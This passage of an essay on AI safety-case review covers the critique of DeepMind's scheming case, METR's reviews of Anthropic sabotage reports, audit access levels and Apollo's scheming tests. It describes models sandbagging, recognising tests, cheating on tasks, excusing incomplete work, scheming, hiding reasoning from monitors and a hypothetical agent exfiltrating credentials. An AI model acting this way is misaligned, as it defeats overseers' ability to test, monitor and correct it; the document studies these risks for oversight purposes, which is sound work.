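The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped to develop. It requires the writer of a safety case to justify each step from evidence to claim and from smaller claims to larger ones. If a step depends on an established way of assuring safety, the reviewer checks that the conditions for using it are met in this case. The reviewer also looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. The aim is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

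The reviewers asked how much more likely each test result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. For evidence E and claim C, this is the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C). A model that lacks stealth will probably fail a long test of secret rule-breaking, but so will a model that is merely bad at planning. The ratio is therefore close to one, and a reviewer learns little about stealth from the failure. The reviewers gave verdicts in words because exact numbers would have been subjective and many of the tests overlapped. They found the exercise useful for examining the evidence, but its results were not directly useful.

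They found serious gaps:

- The main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper's argument was narrower, and covered only harm through scheming.
- The case covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not say whether this meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- DeepMind tested the language model mostly on its own. It did not describe the tools, memory and monitors that would surround the model in use.
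- One premise was that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" for this but provided neither, only a short comparison between AI systems and staff.
- DeepMind listed several defeaters itself. It did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.
- The case was supposed to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but DeepMind gave no measurable sign that it had expired. Meanwhile the company had every reason to improve planning and other abilities that a scheming model could use.

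The tests were also less varied than they looked. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to complete a task. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. The model had to cover its tracks in one and get past a monitoring system in the other. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities tested, but only weakly supported the more important claim that it lacked the stealth and awareness to cause harm in real use.

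The reviewers also objected that DeepMind's argument required Gemini to lack only one of the two abilities, stealth or awareness. A user could give a stealthy model the awareness it lacked by putting the missing information into the prompt, and a model with awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended arguing that the model lacked both abilities.

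One of the reviewers' examples, Knight Capital, is weaker than they suggest. In 2012 the trading firm released faulty software, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The failure involved no stealth, but the loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage, which they also cite, does meet the threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

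### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then built three counter-cases, structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They did not try to show that Gemini would cause severe harm.

The first concerned the tests. A model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged that this could happen but gave no argument that it had not. Behavioural tests also cannot distinguish a model that does not understand its situation from one that understands it and chooses not to act. The reviewers added that engineers usually aim for failure probabilities of around one in a billion in systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can demonstrate such a low probability by testing behaviour alone.

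The second counter-case challenged DeepMind's assumption that people would supervise AI systems at least as well as they supervise employees. DeepMind did not say who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and many copies of one model may share the same fault. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected.

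In the third, the reviewers argued that testing a product is never enough and that a safety case should also cover the organisation that runs the product. DeepMind gave no evidence about how it would control later updates or resist commercial pressure to weaken its safeguards. It also did not show that its test software was secure, although a model that helps to write such software could tamper with it.

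Almost no safety case for a frontier model would meet these standards if they were applied strictly. The reviewers accept that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field and not just DeepMind's work. The review is therefore less useful for deciding between two imperfect cases. A regulator that demanded a failure rate of one in a billion would reject both without learning which developer had been more careful. The narrower findings, such as the nine near-identical tests, are more useful because a developer could fix them within months.

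### What the reviewers had to reconstruct

The reviewers spent much of their time writing material they had not received, including a definition of severe harm and their own model of the system. The model had eleven components, including the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the monitors and the people who approve actions. DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model at the centre.

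The reviewers also worked out how the system might cause harm. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests an agent in an environment with a powerful account and unrestricted internet access, and the agent copies passwords and other credentials to an outside server. The agent would need to be good at hacking and long-term planning, but the reviewers classed stealth and situational awareness as helpful, not necessary, so the accident could happen even if DeepMind's tests were right about both of those abilities. The reviewers rated the system as highly critical, based on the severity of possible harm, how many people it could reach and how easily someone could control it. They called for much more rigorous evidence.

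The reviewers saw many of their main concerns on first reading, so closer exchange with DeepMind might have let them reject the case early. This is a fair criticism of review at a distance, but a regulator could save the same time without reading drafts by refusing to start until a submission included a system description and a risk analysis. The reviewers lacked the power to demand those documents. They still recommend that reviewers do some of this analysis themselves, because it helps them understand the system and keeps them from simply adopting the developer's view.

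A regulator would also have known what the case was for. The reviewers were unsure whether it had informed a deployment decision, because DeepMind's published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the safety case, but a later DeepMind safety policy called the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. They came up with fourteen possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation, and judged the case as though a deployment depended on it. If DeepMind meant it as research, some of their criticism is about things the case was not intended to provide. ONR avoids this problem by requiring each safety case to state which permission the company is seeking.

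### The risk case

A reviewer who reads a finished argument sees what the developer chose to include and may not notice what is missing. Clymer and colleagues propose that the regulator also read a risk case written by outside experts, an approach they describe as putting the AI system "on trial". The idea comes partly from the inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case had missed serious dangers.

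Clymer and colleagues propose that the experts and the developer answer each other several times and also meet in person. They base this on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which consist of outside experts. At those committees' meetings, the public can often take part, discussion that involves no trade secrets goes on the public record, and members vote formally. The regulator would then decide after considering both the developer's safety case and the experts' risk case. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators pay for the risk case, so that at least as much expert effort goes into finding dangers as into arguing that the system is safe.

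This works better with a finished safety case. Critics can hardly attack an argument that changes every week, and a developer could answer each objection by pointing to a newer draft. Unlike the DeepMind counter-cases, the risk case also gives the regulator an account of how the system might do harm. For Model X, the experts might describe how an agent could copy the company's code on a Saturday night, when nobody was answering alarms, and estimate how likely this was. A regulator doesn't need such an account to reject a case, since the developer has to show that the system is safe, but it would help the regulator decide which flaws matter most.

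But a second team costs money and takes time, and it needs much of the developer's evidence to say anything useful. Feakins and colleagues also object that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and this objection deserves weight. Clymer and colleagues recommend risk cases but have not tried one on an AI system. The DeepMind review is the closest thing to such a trial, and it suggests that outside experts can find important flaws even with little access.

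### Long documents that few people read

Critics of sequential review say that it turns safety into paperwork, because a company whose main task is to get a document past a regulator will write for the regulator. The Hazards Forum session provides good evidence that reviewing a fixed text has this drawback. Offshore safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one. Companies are also slow to revise them, because a revision reopens settled questions.

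Waiting for the finished text is probably not the main reason for the length, though. A reviewer who comments on drafts can also ask for more material, and a cautious company will usually add it. The offshore figures come from one industry and include no comparison with cases that reviewers helped to develop. The practitioners wanted safety cases that people could use, not less regulation, and gave examples from sites that already write them. Sellafield presents its evidence at three levels of detail for three audiences. Britain's Low Level Waste Repository has digital safety cases in which a change to one system carries through to the others. The regulator still needs a fixed version of a digital case to assess, and the practitioners think industry and regulators should solve this problem together.

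A regulator can also test whether a safety case is useful. ONR expects companies to involve operations and maintenance staff in producing one, and tells its inspectors to ask whether anyone has checked that the whole case is coherent and makes sense to its users. ONR often finds problems of clarity that the company should have caught itself.

The same check would be easy to apply to an AI developer. The staff who answer Model X's alarms are the people who most need to understand its safety case. An inspector could visit on a Sunday, hand the document to whoever was on duty, and ask them to find in it what to do when an alarm goes off and how soon. If that person could not find the answer, the claim that staff respond within an hour would be in doubt, even if the regulator's experts understood the other 400 pages well.

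## The case for reviewing drafts with the developer

Reviewing a safety case while the developer is still drafting it can leave time to fix the problems the reviewer finds. Suppose an inspector visits the developer of Model X on a Sunday in June, two days before launch, when the safety case is finished, and finds that nobody on duty knows how soon to answer an alarm. The developer can delay the launch, weaken the claim or argue that the problem is small. If the inspector had asked in March, during drafting, the developer could have changed the weekend rota and spent three months collecting evidence that the new one worked. The research organisation METR has tried a version of this approach in three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

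### What a reviewer can do with a draft

Faults are usually easier to fix early because less depends on them. If the developer defines the dangerous task badly in its outline, it may spend weeks on tests that measure the wrong thing. The definition might take an afternoon to correct at the start, but a later correction means running the tests again, and a developer with a launch date will be tempted to reword the claim to fit the results it has.

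Developers also have to collect some evidence as events happen. If the Model X team records when alarms go off but not when staff answer them, no reviewer can reconstruct the response times later. A reviewer who reads the testing plan in March can ask the team to record both.

Talking to the developer's staff helps a reviewer learn what a safety case leaves out. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to reconstruct much of the system around the model, which DeepMind staff could have described in a meeting.

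AI safety research is also too immature for many fixed pass marks. Nuclear regulators can ask how likely a reactor core is to suffer damage, and bank regulators can ask how much a bank might lose in a bad period. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out that frontier AI has no agreed measure of this kind. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that policymakers start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and closely oversee how developers comply. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Without a pass mark, the reviewer and developer have to work out what would count as good evidence for a particular model, preferably before the developer gathers it. But the reviewer is also easier to persuade, because there is no published number to fall back on when the developer's staff disagree.

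### METR's three reviews of Anthropic

METR says it does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although Anthropic and other companies give it access to models. In all three reviews, METR commented on Anthropic's argument about a model the company had already trained. The reviews are therefore mostly a test of collaboration on the document rather than on the system.

| | Pilot sabotage report (October 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March 2026) | Section on automated R&D (May 2026) |
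|---|---|---|---|
| Material METR read | Drafts with and without redactions, an internal review, sample test data | Two versions of the unredacted report, a draft internal review | The report, a nonpublic supplement, material from the previous review |
| Staff interviews | One formal interview, plus calls with staff | None reported | None reported |
| Questions | A checklist and five follow-up topics | More than two dozen | Discussion on Slack; number not given |
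| Redactions in Anthropic's text | Short technical passages | Five passages | None for METR to assess |
| Change in METR's list of issues | From 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 and 3 | 6 minor and 2 significant removed | 1 minor and 1 significant removed |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

In the pilot, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

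An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR worked with Anthropic. Anthropic sent a draft on 20 August, and a small METR team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR then asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview offers only weak reassurance.

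METR's most productive question concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitoring this reasoning is useful only if training has not taught the model to keep bad intentions out of it. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who saw only a finished report would probably have read one based on the mistaken answer.

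METR also asked how Anthropic checked its monitors, what it knew about a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model, how much more computing power it had used than for earlier models, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic replied to all four questions, but METR could not directly verify the computing estimates. METR agreed with Anthropic's redactions and asked for a public summary of some of the redacted information about differences between models. Anthropic added some detail in response.

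The fall in the number of issues understates how much the two sides discussed, since some issues in the final list were new. METR still thought that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without writing about them, and might recognise tests without any visible reasoning. It also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR accepted the overall conclusion partly because the model's abilities were limited, a reason that will weaken as models improve.

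### The Opus 4.6 report

The second review was quicker and relied on written questions. Anthropic shared its report on 11 February 2026, METR returned a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February version of the report, lists two main objections.

One objection was that Opus 4.6 might behave well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. METR had also seen the model misbehave in ways that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for the model's predecessor, although METR had used different software and methods of detecting cheating for the two models. The other objection was that Anthropic gave little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

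The written questions turned up facts that were missing from the report. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed for 4% of the environments and that people had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed faults in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model would probably do worse than the published score. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. Volunteering a mistake can thus make a reviewer trust the rest of a developer's evidence less, so a developer under more pressure might keep quiet.

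Anthropic said it made its redactions to prevent misuse or to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information. METR agreed with all five, but would have preferred one labelled "public safety" to mention operational security as well. It also thought Anthropic could safely publish part of another redacted passage.

### The survey behind the automated R&D section

The third review provides the best argument for bringing reviewers in sooner. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most existing tests for them to show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around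 it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would tick the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%.
- The survey told employees that it was a main input to the decision about whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
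- Five employees initially gave answers that implied higher risk. Anthropic followed up with those five, but not with the others, to clarify what they had meant.
- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five never answered the question directly.

METR also objected that AI could make research dangerously fast without fully automating it. For example, progress might speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

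A reviewer who had read the survey before Anthropic sent it out could have suggested a box for "less than 1%" with almost no effort. By the time METR saw the questions, Anthropic could correct its description of the answers but could not make them more precise without repeating the survey. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. It removed two issues from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to report the missing answer properly and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. These corrections made the report more accurate but did not supply better evidence about Opus 4.6.

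METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Months of public use are good evidence about an existing model, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a launch would not have that evidence.

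### Why METR published two reviews of each report

METR published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, one of the version it first received and one of the revised version. METR (2026) recommends the first to readers, describing it only as the review of the report "as originally received", and gives the same advice about the automated R&D reviews. This is probably because the final report reflects METR's help as well as Anthropic's own work. Britain's nuclear regulator wants to know whether a company can find its own faults, and a review of the first version preserves some evidence of that even after the reviewer has commented.

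The second Opus 4.6 review also shows what the comments achieved. METR rated 15 claims and conclusions in each version, and the only rating that changed was for Anthropic's claim that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. Anthropic had mostly considered reinforcement learning, and METR first objected that such goals could also arise in other stages of training. In the second review, METR dropped the objection and fully agreed with the claim. METR was still uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, and it kept both of its main objections.

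METR made the same recommendations in both reviews. It asked Anthropic to study whether the model recognised tests, to attack its own monitoring systems and to extend the monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%. Nobody could have done all of this in three weeks. But a reader who saw only that METR had removed eight issues might overestimate how much had improved.

One of the removed issues, for example, concerned Anthropic's statement that it knew of no apparent active attempts by the model to obscure its behaviour from a monitor that could read its reasoning. METR had objected that in its reasoning, Opus 4.6 often made excuses for incomplete work, such as calling a wrong result "directionally correct". The second review omits the objection, but METR still lists the habit among its examples of clearly misaligned behaviour.

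### Supervision by a public authority

METR could do this work only because Anthropic invited it. It signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication in both 2026 reviews. METR wants to limit that right in future to removing sensitive information. Anthropic's next major risk report, in August 2026, had no external review when it was published. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested one but had not.

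In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that these companies should be supervised in the way banks are. Supervisors would have broad legal powers to gather information, rather than relying on developers to invite them in, and wide discretion over how to use what they learn. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the proposal but notes that the views are Wills's own.

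Under the proposal, a law would require companies to accept supervision before carrying out certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more documents, observe internal meetings and interview employees at any level. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices between companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a launch, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

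For Model X, a supervisor could read the alarm log every month and ask the weekend staff about a slow response while they still remembered it. The supervisor would also know, before the public heard of the model, that employees were using it. This is a major advantage over the EU's Model Report, which is due only when a model reaches the market.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* develops the idea with examples from finance. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Large banks send supervisors some reports every day. Supervisors mostly examine how a bank manages its risks, and look at the underlying data when a question is especially important or they suspect the bank has misled them. An AI supervisor could similarly check how a developer runs its tests, and repeat one itself if the result was surprising.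 Three to six US companies work at the frontier, by the essay's estimate, so teams of the same size would require 45 to 120 people. A government could afford that number, but might struggle to find enough people with the right expertise.

Wills acknowledges that supervisors might defer too much to companies that know more and pay better. Their discretion can also lead to arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. The longer article behind the proposal, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore limits supervision to cases where no other form of regulation would work and the goal is important enough to justify the risks of that discretion. It is debatable whether AI meets this test. ONR already combines site visits and early talks with formal decisions on finished safety cases, so a country might get much of the benefit of supervision without giving up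 a fixed submission.

Supervision differs from METR's reviews because a supervisor can watch a company closely without editing its safety case. METR has moved towards broader assessment with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies.

### Rolling review of medicines

Medicines regulators can start early in a more limited way, through a rolling review. The company submits each part of its application when the data are ready, for example laboratory studies, then manufacturing data, then clinical trial results. The regulator assesses each part and sends questions while the company is still working on the rest. It decides only after it has the complete application.

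The European Medicines Agency used this procedure for the COVID-19 vaccine from BioNTech and Pfizer. It began reading data on 6 October 2020, received the formal application around 1 December, and recommended approval on 21 December. The agency's standard timetable allows up to 210 days, excluding pauses while the company answers questions.

The agency made its recommendation three weeks after the application, but that figure overstates the time saved because the agency had already been reading for eight weeks. The full eleven weeks were still much shorter than the standard timetable, but the vaccine also had unusual priority for staff time because of the pandemic. The case shows that early reading can shorten the final stage, but not how much of the overall time saved came from rolling review and how much from extra effort.

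For AI, rolling review would work best on parts of a safety case that are unlikely to change. A regulator could assess the developer's definition of severe harm, its test plan and its monitoring rules months before launch. Test results are harder to review early than clinical trial results, because a developer may retrain a model the week after testing it. The regulator would then need to know which earlier findings still applied to the new version. Rolling review keeps one strength of sequential review, which is that the company completes each part before the regulator judges it.

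### Better documents and safer systems

A developer that receives comments on five drafts learns what its reviewer notices. It can respond to an objection by fixing the underlying problem or by finding wording the reviewer will accept, and either reduces the number of remaining objections. Collaborative review is much less useful if developers often change only the wording.

METR's reviews include changes that improve the document, such as adding "modest" to the description of a survey, and changes that improve the evidence, such as checking the environments that a scan missed. The chain-of-thought question may also have contributed to a change in the system. Anthropic (2025) wrote that drafting and working with METR and an internal review team led it to revise its account of how sabotage might happen, and supported changes to training that would make models' reasoning easier to monitor.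 This is the strongest evidence that collaborative review can make AI safer, but it is Anthropic's own account and does not separate METR's influence from that of the company's staff.

Reviewers sometimes drop an objection because they were wrong or lacked information, so a removed objection does not always mean that the developer has learned to please the reviewer. METR had questioned why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research than earlier models. It reasonably dropped the point after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but the public cannot judge the explanation because it does not appear in Anthropic's report.

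To partly remedy a similar problem in Anthropic's tests, METR recommended that the company set aside some methods of testing for bad behaviour and never use them to improve its models, so that a good result would reflect more than practice. A regulator could likewise discuss most of the Model X safety case openly with the developer, but keep back a few questions and tests until the text was final. If the developer had merely learned to satisfy the reviewer, it would probably do worse on these than on the points they had discussed.

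The regulator should also ask what the developer changed after each comment. If staff take two hours to answer Model X's alarms at weekends, the developer can make the claim in the safety case true by changing "one hour" to "two hours". But employees are no safer until the developer hires more weekend staff or stops the model from running when nobody is there to answer.

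## What documents can show and what requires access to staff and systems

Suppose the developer of Model X writes in its revised safety case that weekend staff now answer alarms within an hour. A reviewer who has only the text can check whether this claim fits the rest of the argument, but needs the alarm log, a drill or a conversation with the staff to check whether it is true. The other claims about Model X need different evidence, and one of them would remain uncertain even with full access to the company.

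### The evidence for each claim about Model X

| Claim | Submitted text | Repeated tests | Logs and internal systems | Interviews | Still unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X cannot do the dangerous task | Whether the tests fit the claim | Whether the model fails again with better tools and a larger budget | Full records of the developer's test runs, including any it left out | What the testers tried and gave up on | Whether someone with more skill or money could make the model succeed |
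| The monitor reads every agent session | What the monitor should cover | Whether the monitor picks up sessions that the reviewer starts | Whether the monitor's list of sessions is complete | Which teams use other systems | Sessions that no system recorded |
| Staff act on alarms within an hour | The rota and the procedure | How fast staff respond to an unannounced drill | Response times for past alarms | What "act" means in practice | How staff would respond to a rare, real emergency |
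| The model behaves the same outside tests | Whether the developer has a good argument for this | Little, because every repeat is also a test | How the model behaved in real use, and what training rewarded | Odd behaviour that staff noticed | How the model will behave in situations that have not yet arisen |

The text of a safety case is most useful for assessing the claim about the dangerous task. Google DeepMind's reviewers noticed from the published description alone that most of its situational awareness tests were nearly the same.

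Repeating a test gives only limited evidence of what a model can do, because the result depends on the setup. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a model may finish a long task with one "harness" (the software that gives it prompts, tools and memory) and never finish it with a simpler one. The result also depends on how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, the model is allowed to use. When AISI tested models on simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, and OpenAI recommends that evaluators report such a result as a lower bound. If the developer of Model X stopped at 10 million tokens, it has shown only that the model fails within that budget.

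Models can also cheat on tests. METR's initial results suggested that GPT-5.4 could often complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours once human reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. METR (2026) had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A reviewer therefore needs records of what the model did in each test as well as its score.

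A reviewer can check that the monitor reads every agent session by comparing the list of sessions that the company's computers ran with the list of sessions that the monitor read. The reviewer can also start a few harmless sessions in different teams and see whether the monitor records them. Interviews help because sessions that a research group runs on its own computers may be missing from both lists.

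Even complete coverage does not show that the monitor works well. A researcher from METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the company's Opus 4.6 report. METR has also warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so logs that a model can edit are weak evidence about that model. METR wants developers to protect their logging tools as security-critical equipment.

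The alarm log is the best evidence of response times, but a short log proves little. Suppose it lists 40 alarms and staff answered every one within an hour. If those alarms are a fair sample, the true rate of late responses could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. If only eight of the 40 went off at weekends, the weekend rate could be as high as 31%. A few unannounced weekend drills would narrow this range. Interviews might reveal a different problem, such as staff who click on an alarm to silence it and investigate hours later.

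The claim that the model behaves the same outside tests is the hardest to check. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites research showing that frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, versus none in the comparison runs. A reviewer who saw only the reassuring answers would have missed these signs.

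Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need white-box access, which includes access to the model's internal calculations. Even with more access, a lot of doubt may remain. An essay from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, argues that current methods do not strongly support developers' claims that their checks would have revealed a misaligned model. Anthropic itself was only "moderately confident" that Claude Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk.

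A developer can make the problem more manageable by dividing the claim into smaller ones. Apollo is assessing four such claims at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes. Each needs its own evidence:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control. A reviewer would need the training data and the rewards.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion. A reviewer would need to run tests and read the model's reasoning.
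- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This requires logs of real work.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. A reviewer would have to test the monitors.

### Two scales of access

Two papers published in January 2026 propose scales of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3) for outsiders who test what a model can do.

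| Level | What it adds | Confidence the researchers claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | An outside assessment, mostly of one system, that relies heavily on the company's information | The lowest of the four, but equal to the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and attention to risks across the company | Greater than AAL-1; a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
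| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a wider range of systems, processes and risks | Greater than AAL-2, but not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to check whether the company is deceiving the auditor | Can rule out significant deception, but not yet feasible |
| AL1 | Black-box access: the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers, with minimal background information | Basic assurance, and detection of some weaknesses |
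| AL2 | Grey-box access: a limited view of the model's internals, with substantial background information | More targeted tests that bring out more of the model's abilities |
| AL3 | White-box access: full access to the internals, the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

The AL scale describes access for testing models, so a reviewer with AL3 access to Model X could study its internal calculations for weeks without learning whether anyone responds to the alarms. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions, and they count staff interviews and governance records as forms of access. An AAL-2 audit could therefore cover how staff respond to alarms as well as the model itself.

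Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the access level to the risk, with AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release a model depends on the tests. The EU Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what this means in practice. On their reading, AL1 is the current "best practice", AL2 the "state of the art", and AL3 one of the "more innovative" methods that the Code mentions. The European Commission could interpret the Code differently.

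Deeper access can reveal dangerous abilities that an evaluator would otherwise miss, and more time and information can stop evaluators from overstating a risk. But deeper access takes up the company's staff time and makes leaks more likely. For example, an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out details of its design. Someone who reviews several companies could also pass one company's methods to another without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues think companies can control most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened and document rooms on the company's premises.

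Both scales are proposals based on existing research and practice, so the confidence attached to each level is the researchers' judgement. Several of the researchers who proposed the AAL scale work for METR or Apollo, which would gain work if companies adopted it. Even at AAL-4, an auditor could rule out deception by the company but not an honest mistake. The developer of Model X could give an auditor everything it had and still be wrong about how the model behaves outside tests.

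Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. An auditor might confirm Model X's alarm times in June, assuming the weekend rota stays the same. If the developer cut the rota in August, it could no longer cite the June finding.

### AVERI's test of a Google model

Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, and that summer it ran a pilot with Google DeepMind. According to MINT Research, AVERI's report on the pilot, by Carly Tryens, describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. AVERI used safety questions from an unused reserve held by MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks.

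The pilot addressed a practical problem with outside tests. An evaluator who sends questions to a developer's servers reveals them, and the developer could use them to train its next model. Google DeepMind (2026) compares this to students seeing the exam questions in advance. The evaluator could run the test itself if it had the model's weights, but developers almost never hand those over. The pilot avoided both problems:

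1. AVERI and Google approved the code that would run the test.
2. The encrypted questions and weights went into an "enclave", a protected part of a Google cloud computer whose hardware can prove which code it is running.
3. The model answered the questions there. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.
4. AVERI gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own questions. OpenMined supplied the software for both tests.

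AVERI still had to trust Google on some points, because it could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services verified the proof of what the enclave was running. The extra computation was probably small, below 5% by the chipmaker Nvidia's measurements, and most of the extra effort went into legal agreements and checking code. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work.

A regulator could use this method to ask Model X questions that its developer had never seen, which would make the claim about the dangerous task harder to game. But the pilot was much narrower than an AAL-2 audit because it examined only one model's answers, not how the company operated. The results are also confidential, so the public learned more about the method than about Gemini.

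### Testing only the final version

Outside evaluators usually test the final version of a model, which the developer plans to release. In an essay on training-run assessments, Apollo Research argues that this is not enough to detect scheming. It says these tests fail if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning doesn't reveal what it would do in other situations. Apollo expects signs of scheming to increase partway through training and then disappear, either because the model has learned to hide them or because training has suppressed them.

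It therefore wants outsiders to examine three kinds of material, as MINT Research describes:

- intermediate versions of the model, which evaluators would test themselves;
- training data, rewards and records of what the model did during training;
- the developer's decisions, including its response to warning signs.

Training decisions matter because many reasonable corrections can add up to a bad result. Suppose the Model X team sees alarming reasoning and trains the model on nicer-looking examples. After ten such corrections, the team may have taught the model to hide alarming reasoning, and it would truthfully report in the final safety case that the reasoning looked fine.

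Apollo's own experiments support part of this argument. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released one. The released version schemed half as often when Apollo gave it no particular goal, but its rate of scheming did not change significantly when Apollo strongly pushed it towards one. Anthropic might have fixed part of the problem, or the model might have become better at hiding it, and we cannot tell which from test scores alone. The comparison also shows the danger of testing only an early version. Apollo had recommended against deploying the model and is unsure whether this advice was too cautious.

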